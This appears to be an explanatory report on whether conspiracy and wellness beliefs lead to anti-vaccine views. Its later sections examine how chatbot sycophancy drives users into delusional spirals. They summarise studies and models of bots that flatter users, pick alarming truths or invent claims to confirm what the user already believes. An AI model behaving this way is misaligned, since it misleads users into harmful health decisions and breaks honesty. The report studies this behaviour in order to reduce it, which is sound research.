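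Granados Samayoa and colleagues think believing one conspiracy theory could lead to believing others through a loss of trust. Someone who believes that officials lied about the virus has a reason to doubt them on other matters. But they also point out that most people believe at least one conspiracy theory, while few believe most of them. So most people who accept a first theory must stop well before they develop a general conspiracist outlook.

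### How to compare people with themselves

A better method is to ignore the lasting differences between people and look only at changes within each person. Psychologists often do this with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. Suppose a monthly survey asks people to rate two theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), one about a suppressed cure and one about a cover-up of vaccine harms. The analysis then works as follows:

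1. The researchers estimate each person's usual level of belief in each theory across all the surveys. This is the random intercept. A very distrustful person might usually give the cure theory a 4 and the vaccine theory a 3.
2. They subtract that usual level, and any shift in the whole sample's average, from each answer. If the distrustful person gives the cure theory a 5 in May, and the average has not moved, the deviation is +1.
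3. They test whether people who were above their own usual level on the cure theory in May tended to be above their usual level on the vaccine theory in June.
4. They allow for each person's deviation on the vaccine theory in May, so that a rise which had already happened doesn't count as a new one.

If c is the deviation on the cure theory and v the deviation on the vaccine theory, the model is

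v(June) = a · v(May) + b · c(May) + error

where a is the amount of an earlier deviation in the same belief that carries over, and b is the cross-lagged effect. The model also includes the matching equation in the other direction, from vaccines to the cure.

Lifelong distrust can't produce a positive b by itself, because it is part of a person's usual level, but influences that change over time can. For example, a documentary about drug companies might raise someone's belief in the suppressed cure in May and their suspicion of vaccines in June, without either belief affecting the other. Distress could be another such influence, though it may not be an important one. *Do Stress, Depression, and Anxiety Lead to Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories?* (Fox, Williams and Hill, 2025) followed 970 people over seven monthly surveys and found support for only one of its 15 hypotheses.

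A positive b means that people who become more or less convinced of one theory tend to change their belief in others in the same direction.

### A very small effect

Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory Lead a Person to ...?*, the panel study that Dolan summarised. They first used seven monthly surveys of 498 people in Australia and New Zealand, covering ten theories. Each theory could affect nine others, which gave 90 possible effects. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 90 was statistically significant by itself, but their average was positive and significant.

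Their second study had 978 participants, including some from the United Kingdom, and covered 11 theories over 13 months. They registered their prediction in advance, said that even one significant negative effect would count against it, and found none. One positive effect remained significant after the strict correction, and the average effect was again small and positive.

According to Dolan, the individual effects in the first study were typically a few hundredths of a point on the five-point scale. If the effect were 0.03 per point, for example, and a person went from disagreeing with the suppressed-cure theory to agreeing with it, a rise of two points, the model would predict a rise of 0.06 points in another belief the following month. Participants can choose only whole numbers, so an average rise of 0.06 could mean that six people in a hundred moved up one step, perhaps from "strongly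 disagree" to "disagree", and the other 94 didn't move.

If the effect is causal, the same arithmetic limits what an assistant could achieve by correcting turn 5. If it persuaded a hundred users to stop believing in the suppressed cure, about six would lower their belief in some other theory by one step. The effect on vaccine beliefs could be larger than average, since both theories involve drug companies and regulators. The first study can't show whether it is, because none of its individual effects was reliable. The average also covers theories about the September 11 attacks and fluoride, so it is a poor guide to any one pair of theories.

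Even the small average effect is disputed. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and Olsson reanalysed the same data in *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories*, adding two other kinds of model. A latent change score model relates the change in a person's belief between one survey and the next to the person's earlier level of belief. A STARTS model splits each answer into a part that never changes, a part that changes slowly and a part that lasts for only one survey, such as the effect of a passing mood or a careless click. Some models gave positive effects, some negative and some none. A negative effect would mean that believing one theory makes people less inclined to believe others later. The researchers conclude that the original effects may be spurious and that it was too early to call them causal.

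The reanalysis doesn't show that the true effect is zero. These models define change in different ways, so their results should be expected to differ somewhat. But a large effect would probably have survived a reasonable change of model, and the reported effect did not. Williams and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, although they had already acknowledged in their paper that influences that change over time could explain the results.

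Surveys may also be too far apart to show which belief changed first. If one conspiracy belief changes another within a day, surveys a month apart will record both changes at once. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov examine models in which two variables can affect each other within a single survey wave, and question whether the standard models can establish effects between waves. A stronger test is to change one belief in an experiment and see whether others change too, as researchers have done using conversations with AI.

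### How little most beliefs change

The models may disagree partly because people's beliefs changed so little. In *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often* (2024), Williams, Ling and colleagues measured how much the beliefs of the 498 Australians and New Zealanders changed over the seven surveys. About 91 percent of the variation in overall conspiracy scores was between people. The standard deviation between people was 0.73 points, while a typical person's own score varied by only 0.16 points from month to month, and some of that was measurement error.

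For each theory, a few people went from disagreeing or being neutral to agreeing, and a similar number went the other way. Average belief did not trend upward, even though the surveys took place in 2021, during lockdowns and the vaccine rollout. Williams and colleagues conclude that if people are drawn into conspiracy theories, it usually happens fairly gradually.

Two of the ten theories in that survey are close to turns 5 and 6. At the start, 17.9 percent of participants agreed that drug companies have suppressed a cure for cancer, making it the most popular theory. Only 5.8 percent agreed that vaccines are harmful and that governments and drug companies are covering this up, so at least two thirds of those who believed in the suppressed cure did not accept the vaccine theory. Six months later the figures were 20.2 and 8.8 percent. The rise may be partly because people with stronger conspiracy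 beliefs were somewhat more likely to stay in the study.

Longer and larger surveys had similar results. Bale's master's thesis, *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief* (2026), analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people. Belief in particular theories was slightly more stable than general suspicion, although psychologists had expected it to fluctuate more with events. Differences between people accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in particular beliefs, compared with 88 percent for general suspicion. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) used annual surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders to test a different possible cause, unmet needs such as the need for a sense of control. It also found stable differences between people and only small effects within the same person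 over time.

This stability favours the trait explanation, and distrust is a strong candidate for the trait. *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* reports a correlation of −0.79 between people's usual level of trust in institutions and their usual level of conspiracy belief. Within individuals, the main finding was that people who were above or below their own usual level at one survey tended to stay there at the next. A user who reaches turn 5 has probably distrusted drug companies for some time.

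The stable beliefs in the surveys are compatible with the burst of new endorsements on Twitter, because the two kinds of study looked at different people and different theories. The Twitter users were already spreading conspiracy theories, and the theories were new at the time. Most of the survey participants rejected nearly all the theories they rated, which had been circulating for a while. Williams and colleagues warn that beliefs may change much more when a theory first appears. They also found that people with higher conspiracy scores varied more from month to month, though someone who strongly disagrees with every theory has little room to vary. Beliefs could therefore change rapidly in a small group and barely affect a survey average.

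### Does the theory come before the hesitancy?

In turn 6, the user makes an anti-vaccine claim and considers delaying a child's shots. The claim may have led to the hesitation, but people may also hesitate first and then look for a theory that justifies it.

*Do Conspiracy Theories Shape or Rationalize Vaccination Hesitancy Over Time?* (2023) tested whether conspiracy beliefs lead to vaccine hesitancy or follow from it, using surveys from the 2021 COVID vaccination campaign. In a Dutch panel surveyed three times, each predicted the other later on. In an American panel surveyed twice, hesitancy predicted later conspiracy beliefs, but not the reverse. The evidence that hesitancy comes first was therefore more consistent.

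An Australian study found the opposite. Coelho, Foster and colleagues, in *Increased belief in vaccination conspiracy theories predicts increases in vaccination hesitancy* (2022), surveyed 500 adults five times over four months of the same year and used a random-intercept model. When people's belief in vaccine conspiracy theories rose, their hesitancy tended to rise later, but not the other way round. The studies might conflict because the countries were at different stages of their vaccine rollouts. The choice of model might also explain the conflict, since Sorjonen and colleagues got different results when they tried several models on one set of data.

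Three experiments in *The fear factor* lend some support to the idea that vaccine hesitancy can come before conspiracy beliefs. In two of them, the researchers made some participants more afraid than others. Greater fear increased vaccine hesitancy, and the more hesitant participants also held stronger anti-vaccine conspiracy beliefs. In the third, all the participants were afraid, and the researchers asked some to imagine not getting vaccinated against a made-up disease. Those participants became more hesitant, and hesitancy in turn predicted conspiracy beliefs and a sense of closeness to people who distrust official accounts. The researchers manipulated fear and the imagined choice but not hesitancy itself, so its link to conspiracy beliefs is still a correlation.

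The parent in turn 6 may have been afraid of the two-year-old's shots before the conversation began and accepted the autism claim because it seemed to justify that fear. In that case, the talk of herbs and hidden cures did not lead to the hesitation, and correcting the claim about the insomnia cure would not reduce the fear.

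## How well does an interest in wellness predict anti-vaccine belief?

People who favour alternative medicine tend to view vaccines less favourably. But these views are linked mostly to a few beliefs about nature and medicine, and only weakly to what people take or practise. An assistant can infer almost nothing about a user's view of vaccines from a question about magnesium or melatonin at turn 1. It may be able to infer slightly more at turn 2, where the user wants herbs instead of prescription pills.

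Most of the research is about complementary and alternative medicine, which covers treatments outside standard medical practice, such as acupuncture, homeopathy and reiki. Wellness is broader, since many people take magnesium or watch their diet without thinking of it as alternative medicine.

### Using alternative medicine and believing in it

Bryden, Browne and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,697 Australian adults for *Anti-vaccination and pro-CAM attitudes both reflect magical beliefs about health* (CAM is complementary and alternative medicine). People who viewed complementary medicine more favourably tended to view vaccination less favourably, with a correlation of −0.437, fairly strong for a survey of this kind. The link was mainly between attitudes, and the researchers found no evidence that practitioners were turning their clients against vaccines.

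The researchers also measured two kinds of belief that might explain the link. Holistic beliefs concern how mind and body affect each other and how general wellness helps people resist disease. Someone who thinks stress is ruining their sleep holds a holistic belief, and most doctors would agree with it. Magical beliefs involve basic confusions about what can influence health. Together, the two kinds of belief accounted for 43 percent of what the two attitudes had in common, and magical beliefs were by far the stronger predictor of both attitudes.

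People who use alternative medicine tend to support vaccines less. In *Going against the Herd* (Browne and colleagues, 2015), an Australian survey, this was true for 9 of the 12 therapies covered, based on use in the past year. Later work suggests that use is mostly a rough guide to belief. For *Non-scientific mindsets predict a gap between past vaccine behaviors and future intentions*, Sulik and colleagues surveyed 1,905 people in Argentina, Germany and the United States about COVID and flu vaccines. Using complementary medicine predicted hesitancy only weakly, and in Argentina the association shrank to about zero after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics.

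Beliefs were better predictors, especially the belief that natural and biomedical care are opposed. Ernst (2025), a prominent critic of alternative medicine, notes in the summary *Vaccine hesitancy and SCAM use* that belief in naturalness predicted vaccine attitudes more consistently across the three countries than other health beliefs did. The questionnaire included the statement that treatments should use only natural ingredients. In turn 2, then, the words "in place of" are more informative than the word "herbal". But even "in place of" is a weak sign of anti-vaccine belief, because many doctors would also rather avoid prescribing sleeping pills.

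Sulik and colleagues also found that distrust of science rose steadily with resistance to vaccines. Magical and paranormal beliefs, such as the idea that colours can improve the body's "energy vibration", rose less steeply among the most resistant people. Belief in energy healing may therefore be a better sign of mild doubt than of firm refusal.

Trusting alternative medicine might make people hesitant about vaccines, or distrust of conventional medicine might push people toward alternative treatments and away from vaccines. Hornsey, Lobera and Díaz Catalán (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Vaccine hesitancy is strongly associated with distrust of conventional medicine*. They asked a representative sample of 5,200 Spanish residents how much they trusted acupuncture, reiki, homeopathy, chemotherapy and antidepressants. According to Ernst (2020), in *Vaccine hesitancy and so-called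 alternative medicine (SCAM)*, distrust of the conventional treatments was strongly associated with hesitancy, particularly among people who used alternative medicine, while trust in the alternative treatments was a relatively weak predictor.

One survey can't establish which attitude came first, but the result fits the second explanation better. It also suggests that the remark about doctors in turn 3 is a better sign of someone's views on vaccines than the friend's energy healing in turn 2, although the remark is reasonable and many people who accept vaccines would make it.

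General conspiracy belief predicts vaccine attitudes about as well as attitudes to alternative medicine do. In *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) asked 5,323 people in 24 countries about four conspiracy theories that didn't mention health, including ones about the deaths of President Kennedy and Princess Diana. Belief in these theories correlated at 0.33 with anti-vaccine attitudes. In six Western countries, including Australia and the United States, it explained 17 to 27 percent of the variation in those attitudes, compared with about 19 percent implied by the correlation in Bryden's survey. People who dislike being told what to do and people who feel disgust at blood and needles were also more negative about vaccines, but education made no difference.

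### Spirituality

Spirituality is an even weaker predictor, and the results depend on how researchers measure it. Dutch studies, including work by the psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens, have consistently linked it to scepticism about vaccines and about science in general. Kosarkova, Malinakova and colleagues (2021) surveyed 459 adults for *Vaccine Refusal in the Czech Republic Is Associated with Being Spiritual* and found that refusing a COVID vaccine was associated with being spiritual but having no religious affiliation.

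A larger survey found a much weaker link. Barbieri, Lombardo and colleagues (2025), in *Spirituality, Conspiracy Beliefs, and Use of Complementary Medicine in Vaccine Attitudes*, surveyed 1,388 people from a random sample of adults in South Tyrol, a region of northern Italy with a history of vaccine hesitancy. Their spirituality scale asked about feelings of awe and gratitude, for example in nature. Scores correlated at 0.135 with seeing COVID vaccines as harmful and at 0.076 with seeing the mandatory childhood vaccines as harmful. Squaring these correlations shows that spirituality scores explain less than 2 percent of the variation in views of COVID vaccines and less than 1 percent for childhood vaccines.

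Spirituality was not significantly associated with how many COVID shots people had received, whether they'd had a flu shot or whether they would vaccinate a child. People who said the pandemic had made them more supportive of childhood vaccination even scored higher on spirituality than people whose views hadn't changed.

The disagreement with the Czech survey may come from the scale, since someone can feel awe in the mountains without holding unusual beliefs about medicine. *Can you feel meaning*, a more recent study, also found that spirituality by itself did not predict vaccine scepticism. Spirituality predicted it only among people who strongly associated abstract concepts with bodily sensations. That second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

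### Conspirituality

In *The Emergence of Conspirituality* (2011), Charlotte Ward and David Voas gave a name to the overlap between New Age spirituality and conspiracy belief. Conspirituality combines the conspiracy theory that a secret group controls politics and society, or is trying to, with the New Age conviction that humanity is going through a change in consciousness. Ward and Voas thought this was an odd mixture, because New Age spirituality is optimistic and attracts more women, while conspiracy theory is pessimistic and attracts more men. Their evidence came mainly from websites and prominent figures, so it shows that the mixture exists but not how common it is.

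Surveys find some overlap. In South Tyrol, people with higher spirituality scores were somewhat more inclined to conspiracy thinking, and people who had consulted a complementary practitioner in the past year scored higher on spirituality than those who had not. But spirituality was unrelated to trust in institutions, which counts against the idea that spiritual people generally suspect a hidden power. In Barbieri and colleagues' statistical model, spirituality accounted for less than 5 percent of the association between conspiracy thinking and seeing COVID vaccines as harmful, so the two seem to be linked largely independently of spirituality.

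Correlations like these also can't show how many people hold both convictions strongly, and much of the remaining evidence is individual stories. *The Convergence of Anti-Vaccine Content and Alt-Right Extremism* (Vedantambe, 2026) retells one that closely follows the suspected route. A mother looking for breastfeeding advice began following alternative medical advice, stopped vaccinating her children for fear of toxins, and eventually came to believe conspiracy theories from far-right videos. Vedantambe then spent five days on TikTok with a new account to see what the app would recommend. Vedantambe first searched for phrases such as "medical freedom" and "vaccine choice", so the test began well past the point where a wellness user would start. A later search for "crunchy" (natural living) content brought up many videos warning people about the pipeline Vedantambe was looking for.

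### How people become sceptical of vaccines

Interviews are better than surveys at recording how someone's doubts began, though they rely on memory. For *Understanding Vaccine Skepticism*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, ten Kate interviewed 31 highly educated Dutch parents who were or had been sceptical about childhood vaccination. Twelve had eventually accepted every vaccine, sometimes late, nine had accepted some, and ten had refused all of them for at least one child.

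All the parents remembered something that had set off their doubts, and its effect depended on how they already thought about health. Those with what ten Kate calls a nature-centred view came to question whether vaccination works at all, and they looked for answers in homeopathy or in anthroposophy, a spiritual philosophy with its own doctors and schools. Some of their stories do start with wellness. One mother began to wonder after her yoga teacher advised her to think carefully before vaccinating her newborn. Another had subscribed for years to a magazine about spirituality and alternative health, and while she was pregnant, an article in it convinced her that vaccines were dangerous.

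These parents resemble 29 Australian parents interviewed earlier, who had rejected or postponed vaccines. *Trait reactance and trust in doctors as predictors of vaccination behavior* summarises those interviews, in which many of the parents saw complementary medicine as a natural way to strengthen the immune system and saw vaccines as toxic.

Other parents in the Dutch study took a science-centred view. They accepted the principle of vaccination but worried about side effects, and they searched medical databases or sought out specialists. One became doubtful after her son stopped breathing on the day of a vaccination and a paramedic blamed the vaccine. Another saw a documentary about girls who had fallen ill after the HPV vaccine. Several started reading about vaccination because they were expecting a baby. An assistant that looked only for an interest in herbs and energy healing would have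 missed all of these parents.

Some people turned to alternative medicine after bad experiences with doctors. One mother felt that her GP and the children's health centre had dismissed her daughter's illnesses and blamed her for them. She went to a homeopath, who took her seriously and told her that vaccines had caused the illnesses. A record of her conversations would show homeopathy before anti-vaccine claims, but her bad experience with the GP came before both.

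One parent began almost exactly where the user is at turn 3. She had read about the drug industry's financial interests, and her own work as a researcher had already given her doubts. She looked into the evidence, decided that the benefits outweighed the risks and vaccinated her son. Another began to seriously doubt vaccines after a close friend told her they were dangerous. She asked her GP and her fertility specialist, and eventually gave her son more vaccines than the national programme includes.

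Religion and politics are also linked to lower vaccine acceptance. Orthodox Protestants in the Netherlands have long been less willing to vaccinate, although younger generations are more willing. In Sulik's survey, conservative political views were associated with lower acceptance of vaccines in Germany and the United States, but not in Argentina.

Everyone ten Kate interviewed had been sceptical at some point, so the interviews can't show how many people with nature-centred views never have doubts. A survey experiment in the same thesis, with about 1,670 Dutch adults, gives a better idea. A nature-oriented worldview had no measurable relationship with support for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, while a science-oriented worldview predicted stronger support. So although a preference for nature is prominent in the stories of parents who refuse vaccines, it doesn't distinguish supporters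 from doubters in a broad sample.

### How many wellness users refuse vaccines?

Wellness practices are far more common than refusing childhood vaccines. In the 2022 US National Health Interview Survey, 36.7 percent of adults had used at least one of seven complementary approaches, including yoga, meditation and massage, in the past year. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 3.6 percent of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine in the 2024–25 school year. If children's families use these approaches at the same rate as adults in general, then even if every exempt child came from a family that uses them, only about 10 percent of the children in those families would be exempt. The true share must be lower, since some exempt children come from other families.

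That limit applies only to vaccines required for school. Many more adults skip flu or COVID shots, and many more parents worry about vaccines than refuse them. In the 24-country survey, 54 percent of participants scored on the sceptical side of the scale's midpoint, but Hornsey and colleagues asked about concerns, such as whether any childhood vaccine might be unsafe, and did not measure whether anyone had turned a vaccine down.

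A direct figure for the overlap is harder to find. The average spirituality scores in the South Tyrol survey imply that roughly a fifth of participants had consulted a complementary practitioner in the past year. Those participants saw vaccines as more harmful than the others did, but an average harm score doesn't show how many refuse vaccination. These surveys don't offer even an average for people who only take supplements or ask about herbs, the group an assistant meets at turns 1 and 2.

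Even with a correlation as strong as Bryden's, most wellness users could still accept vaccines. Suppose that 5 percent of a population rejects vaccines, and that attitudes to vaccines and to complementary medicine both follow a bell curve, with Bryden's correlation of 0.437 between liking complementary medicine and disliking vaccines. Among the third of people keenest on complementary medicine, about 10 percent would reject vaccines, compared with about 2 percent of everyone else. Roughly 70 percent of all rejecters would belong to that keen third, so a study of rejecters alone would find mostly enthusiasts for complementary medicine. If the correlation were 0.1, closer to the figures for spirituality, about 6 percent of the highest-scoring third would reject vaccines, barely more than the 5 percent in the whole population.

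Most enthusiasts for alternative medicine don't see it as a replacement for conventional medicine. Ernst (2023), in *Interest in so-called alternative medicine is linked to vaccination coverage*, describes a survey that sorted people into five groups by their attitudes. Even in the group most favourable to alternative medicine, very few disagreed that it should only complement conventional treatment. Attitudes to alternative medicine explained very little of people's vaccine hesitancy. Vaccine-hesitant people who liked alternative medicine often also distrusted health agencies, held radical political views or had low incomes.

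## How does a chatbot conversation differ from a social media feed?

On social media, other people supply most of what draws a user from one subject to another. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user chooses the subjects and only the assistant replies. Many of the gateways that researchers found on Telegram, Facebook and Twitter depend on features that a private chat lacks, so they don't apply unchanged to chatbots. But a chatbot's sycophancy can also influence what users believe, and a 2026 mathematical model shows how it could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief about vaccines.

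### What moves a user in each setting

A chatbot conversation has no audience like the one on Twitter. The Twitter researchers told Walsh that users found new theories through searches or the platform's algorithm, then tweeted them to test the reaction, and that extreme ideas tended to win more retweets.

| | Social platform | Chat with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new subjects | Recommendations, invitation links, searches, other people's posts | The user's own messages, sometimes the assistant's suggestions |
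| Who responds | Many people, who may disagree | One assistant |
| Reward for an extreme claim | Retweets, replies, attention | The assistant's agreement or praise |
| What carries over | Groups joined, accounts followed | The conversation so far, any stored memory |

A chat has no group invitations, like-minded contacts or comments from strangers. If a user mentions energy healing, only the user or the assistant can bring up vaccines. The tendency to move between theories that are close in meaning could still appear in a chat, since a person can do that alone.

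A chat also has no bystanders, so if the assistant lets the claim in turn 5 pass, nobody else in the conversation will challenge it.

A chatbot can suggest where to take a conversation next, which partly resembles a feed's recommendations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a chatbot that offered to explore a user's idea about stillness and machine sentience more deeply, calling it "a huge potential angle" for research. The chatbots in these logs ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. The logs came from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so we can't infer from that share how often this happens in ordinary chats.

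### A model of one user and one chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. Their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model the true answer is that they are safe. The user is Bayesian, meaning that they revise their belief exactly as the rules of probability require. Each round of conversation has four steps:

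1. The user states an opinion, which varies with how sure they are. Someone who is 80 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in about four rounds out of five, and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The bot privately looks up some relevant facts, two per round in the simulations. It does not know which answer is right.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply is a true fact picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion they have just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
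4. The user updates their belief, taking the reply to be impartial.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The bot never tries to persuade the user of a particular answer. If the user comes to believe something false, the cause is the feedback loop between what they say and how the bot replies.

Suppose the user says they have doubts about the flu shot. One of the day's two headlines reports that a new study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial bot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study found a link.

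In the simulations, each fact points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. An alarming fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous as in one where they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5. A reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. If the user has heard n more alarming facts than reassuring ones, then

odds on danger = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

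A user who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, and being 99 percent sure requires odds of 99 to 1. A surplus of 11 alarming facts raises the odds to about 86 to 1, and a surplus of 12 raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent.

Chandra and colleagues call any growth in the user's confidence in the false answer a delusional spiral. They call the spiral catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99 percent during the conversation. They chose a high threshold to represent when someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

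### What the simulations found

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with every user starting at 50 percent. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare and happened only when chance produced a long run of misleading facts. Under the model's probabilities, that happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. Spirals were already significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and became more common as the rate rose. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The bot's replies then didn't depend on the truth, so users became convinced of whichever answer they favoured early on.

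The researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but the sycophantic bot caused more at every rate above zero, because its replies pushed the user further in the direction they were already leaning.

Requiring the bot to tell the truth reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which true fact to share. Each of its two facts has a 40 percent chance of wrongly suggesting danger, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. A truthful but fully sycophantic bot can therefore give a frightened user an alarming fact in 64 percent of rounds, compared with 40 percent for an impartial bot. The user mistakes these facts for a random sample and concludes that alarming facts are common.

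Warning the user helped much more. In this version of the model, the user knows the bot may be sycophantic and estimates its sycophancy rate along with the answer about vaccines. Spirals became so rare that, according to the trade site PPC Land, the researchers' charts stop at 1.5 percent for warned users, compared with 60 percent for unwarned users. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. At higher rates, users could easily spot the flattery. But a user who has learned to ignore the bot stays near 50 percent confidence, so the warning protects them from the false belief but doesn't help them reach the true one.

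The two measures worked less well together than one might hope. Warned users were more likely to spiral with a truthful sycophantic chatbot than with one that made things up, probably because selective truths look more like honest reporting.

Still, the risk that remains for a warned user is necessarily small, because a rational person with an accurate picture of how the bot works should be wrong only about one time in a hundred when they are 99 percent sure. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people are also less careful than the ideal user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose delusional conversations with chatbots became news stories, both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral.

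### What an earlier belief could change

The model covers a single question, so it leaves out a user's views on herbs or suppressed cures. An earlier gateway belief could matter only by changing the user's starting belief about vaccines, and any later change in that belief would come from the bot's replies. This is an inference, since Chandra and colleagues did not build the model to study gateways.

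However, the starting belief can matter a lot. A user who leans toward danger needs fewer alarming facts to reach 99 percent, and also voices that opinion more often, which gives a sycophantic bot more chances to support it. The table shows both effects for an unwarned user whose bot is always sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues report the 50 percent result, and the other rows come from applying their rules to other starting points.

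| Starting belief that vaccines are dangerous | Surplus of alarming facts needed | Chance of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 15 | 3% |
| 40% | 13 | 26% |
| 50% | 12 | 50% |
| 60% | 11 | 74% |
| 77% | 9 | 97% |

If believing in a suppressed cure moved someone from 40 to 60 percent, their risk would nearly triple. But the panel surveys found very small effects, so there is little reason to expect a shift that large. Most people who ask about supplements probably start well below 23 percent, where the model's user nearly always ends up believing the truth, even with a bot that only flatters.

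### How sycophantic are chatbots?

In the model, the sycophancy rate π determines which way a user drifts. If a user is already almost certain that vaccines are dangerous and says so every round, sycophantic replies always support that view and impartial replies support it 40 percent of the time. The share of supporting replies is then π + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than half only if π is above one sixth, or about 17 percent. Below that, even a convinced user tends to drift back toward the truth, though more slowly than with an impartial bot. For a bot that tells only the truth, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 42 percent.

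Chandra and colleagues estimate that leading models have sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent, citing *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how chatbots responded when their answers to mathematical and medical questions were challenged. The chatbots switched between right and wrong answers in 58.2 percent of cases, but went from right to wrong in only 14.7 percent. *FIGS* (2026), which compares tests of sycophancy, points out that the 58.2 percent figure includes chatbots that corrected a mistake after a valid challenge. It is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot supports a falsehood.

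Models gave in less often in more recent medical tests. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which simulated users pressed false medical claims on five models. When a model had already answered correctly, it gave in to 7 percent of challenges. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4 to 14.1 percent, all below the 17 percent threshold. Models gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians than to laypeople. Citing fake evidence made a challenge less effective, perhaps because the models examined the evidence more closely.

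But tests like these can miss the selective use of true facts that makes the model's truthful bot dangerous. SycEval's graders checked only whether an answer was correct, so a chatbot could still pass if it kept its correct answer but dwelt on allergic reactions to vaccines.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a broader measure that also counts failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages to draw out unwarranted agreement and tried them on 14 models, all older than today's best. The models' rates ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. None of these studies measured π, but the spread suggests that using a single rate for all chatbots makes little sense.

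Chandra and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, because users often reward answers that agree with them. Newer evidence suggests that this is only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Developers who changed only how they use ratings would therefore probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

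### Questions, convictions and memory

The model's user states an opinion in every round, but real users often ask questions. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, some of them medical, and rewrote each one as a statement, a belief and a firm conviction. The three AI models they tested showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions, much more when responding to the other versions, and the most when the user expressed a conviction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern, with unwarranted agreement averaging 34 percent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent when the user seemed open to it.

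If this holds for the example conversation, sycophancy is least likely at turns 1 and 2, where the user asks about magnesium and herbs, and most likely at turns 5 and 6, where the user makes assertions. The model's fixed rate would then overstate the danger for a curious user and understate it for a convinced one. Dubois and colleagues also found that having a model rephrase the user's statement as a question, then answer that question, reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. An assistant could do this with the claim about the suppressed cure, regardless of where it predicts the conversation is heading.

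Stored memory can also raise the sycophancy rate. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for one model to 21.4 for another. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and also found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement.

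Stored notes give an earlier belief another way to influence later conversations, which the Bayesian model leaves out. Suppose an assistant stores a note after turn 5 that the user distrusts drug companies and prefers natural remedies. Weeks later, the note could make the assistant slower to challenge the claim that vaccines cause autism, even if believing in the hidden cure had not changed the user's view of vaccines. None of these studies tested that sequence, but the note is the closest chat equivalent to a platform's record of which groups a person has joined.

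The conversation itself has a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a long conversation containing personal material, unwarranted agreement rose by about 2 points. An equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it slightly, so length alone did not cause the rise. Length may matter more in much longer conversations. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, notes that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of its Bing chatbot's sessions in 2023 after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

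The simulated bot also responds only to the user's latest opinion in each round. A real chatbot can read its own earlier replies and tends to stay consistent with them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later.

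Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded within a turn or so. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages. The study can't establish causes because it had few participants, all of them severe cases, and wasn't an experiment. But it suggests that an assistant that agrees with the claim about the hidden cure at turn 5 may be less likely to correct the user at turn 6.

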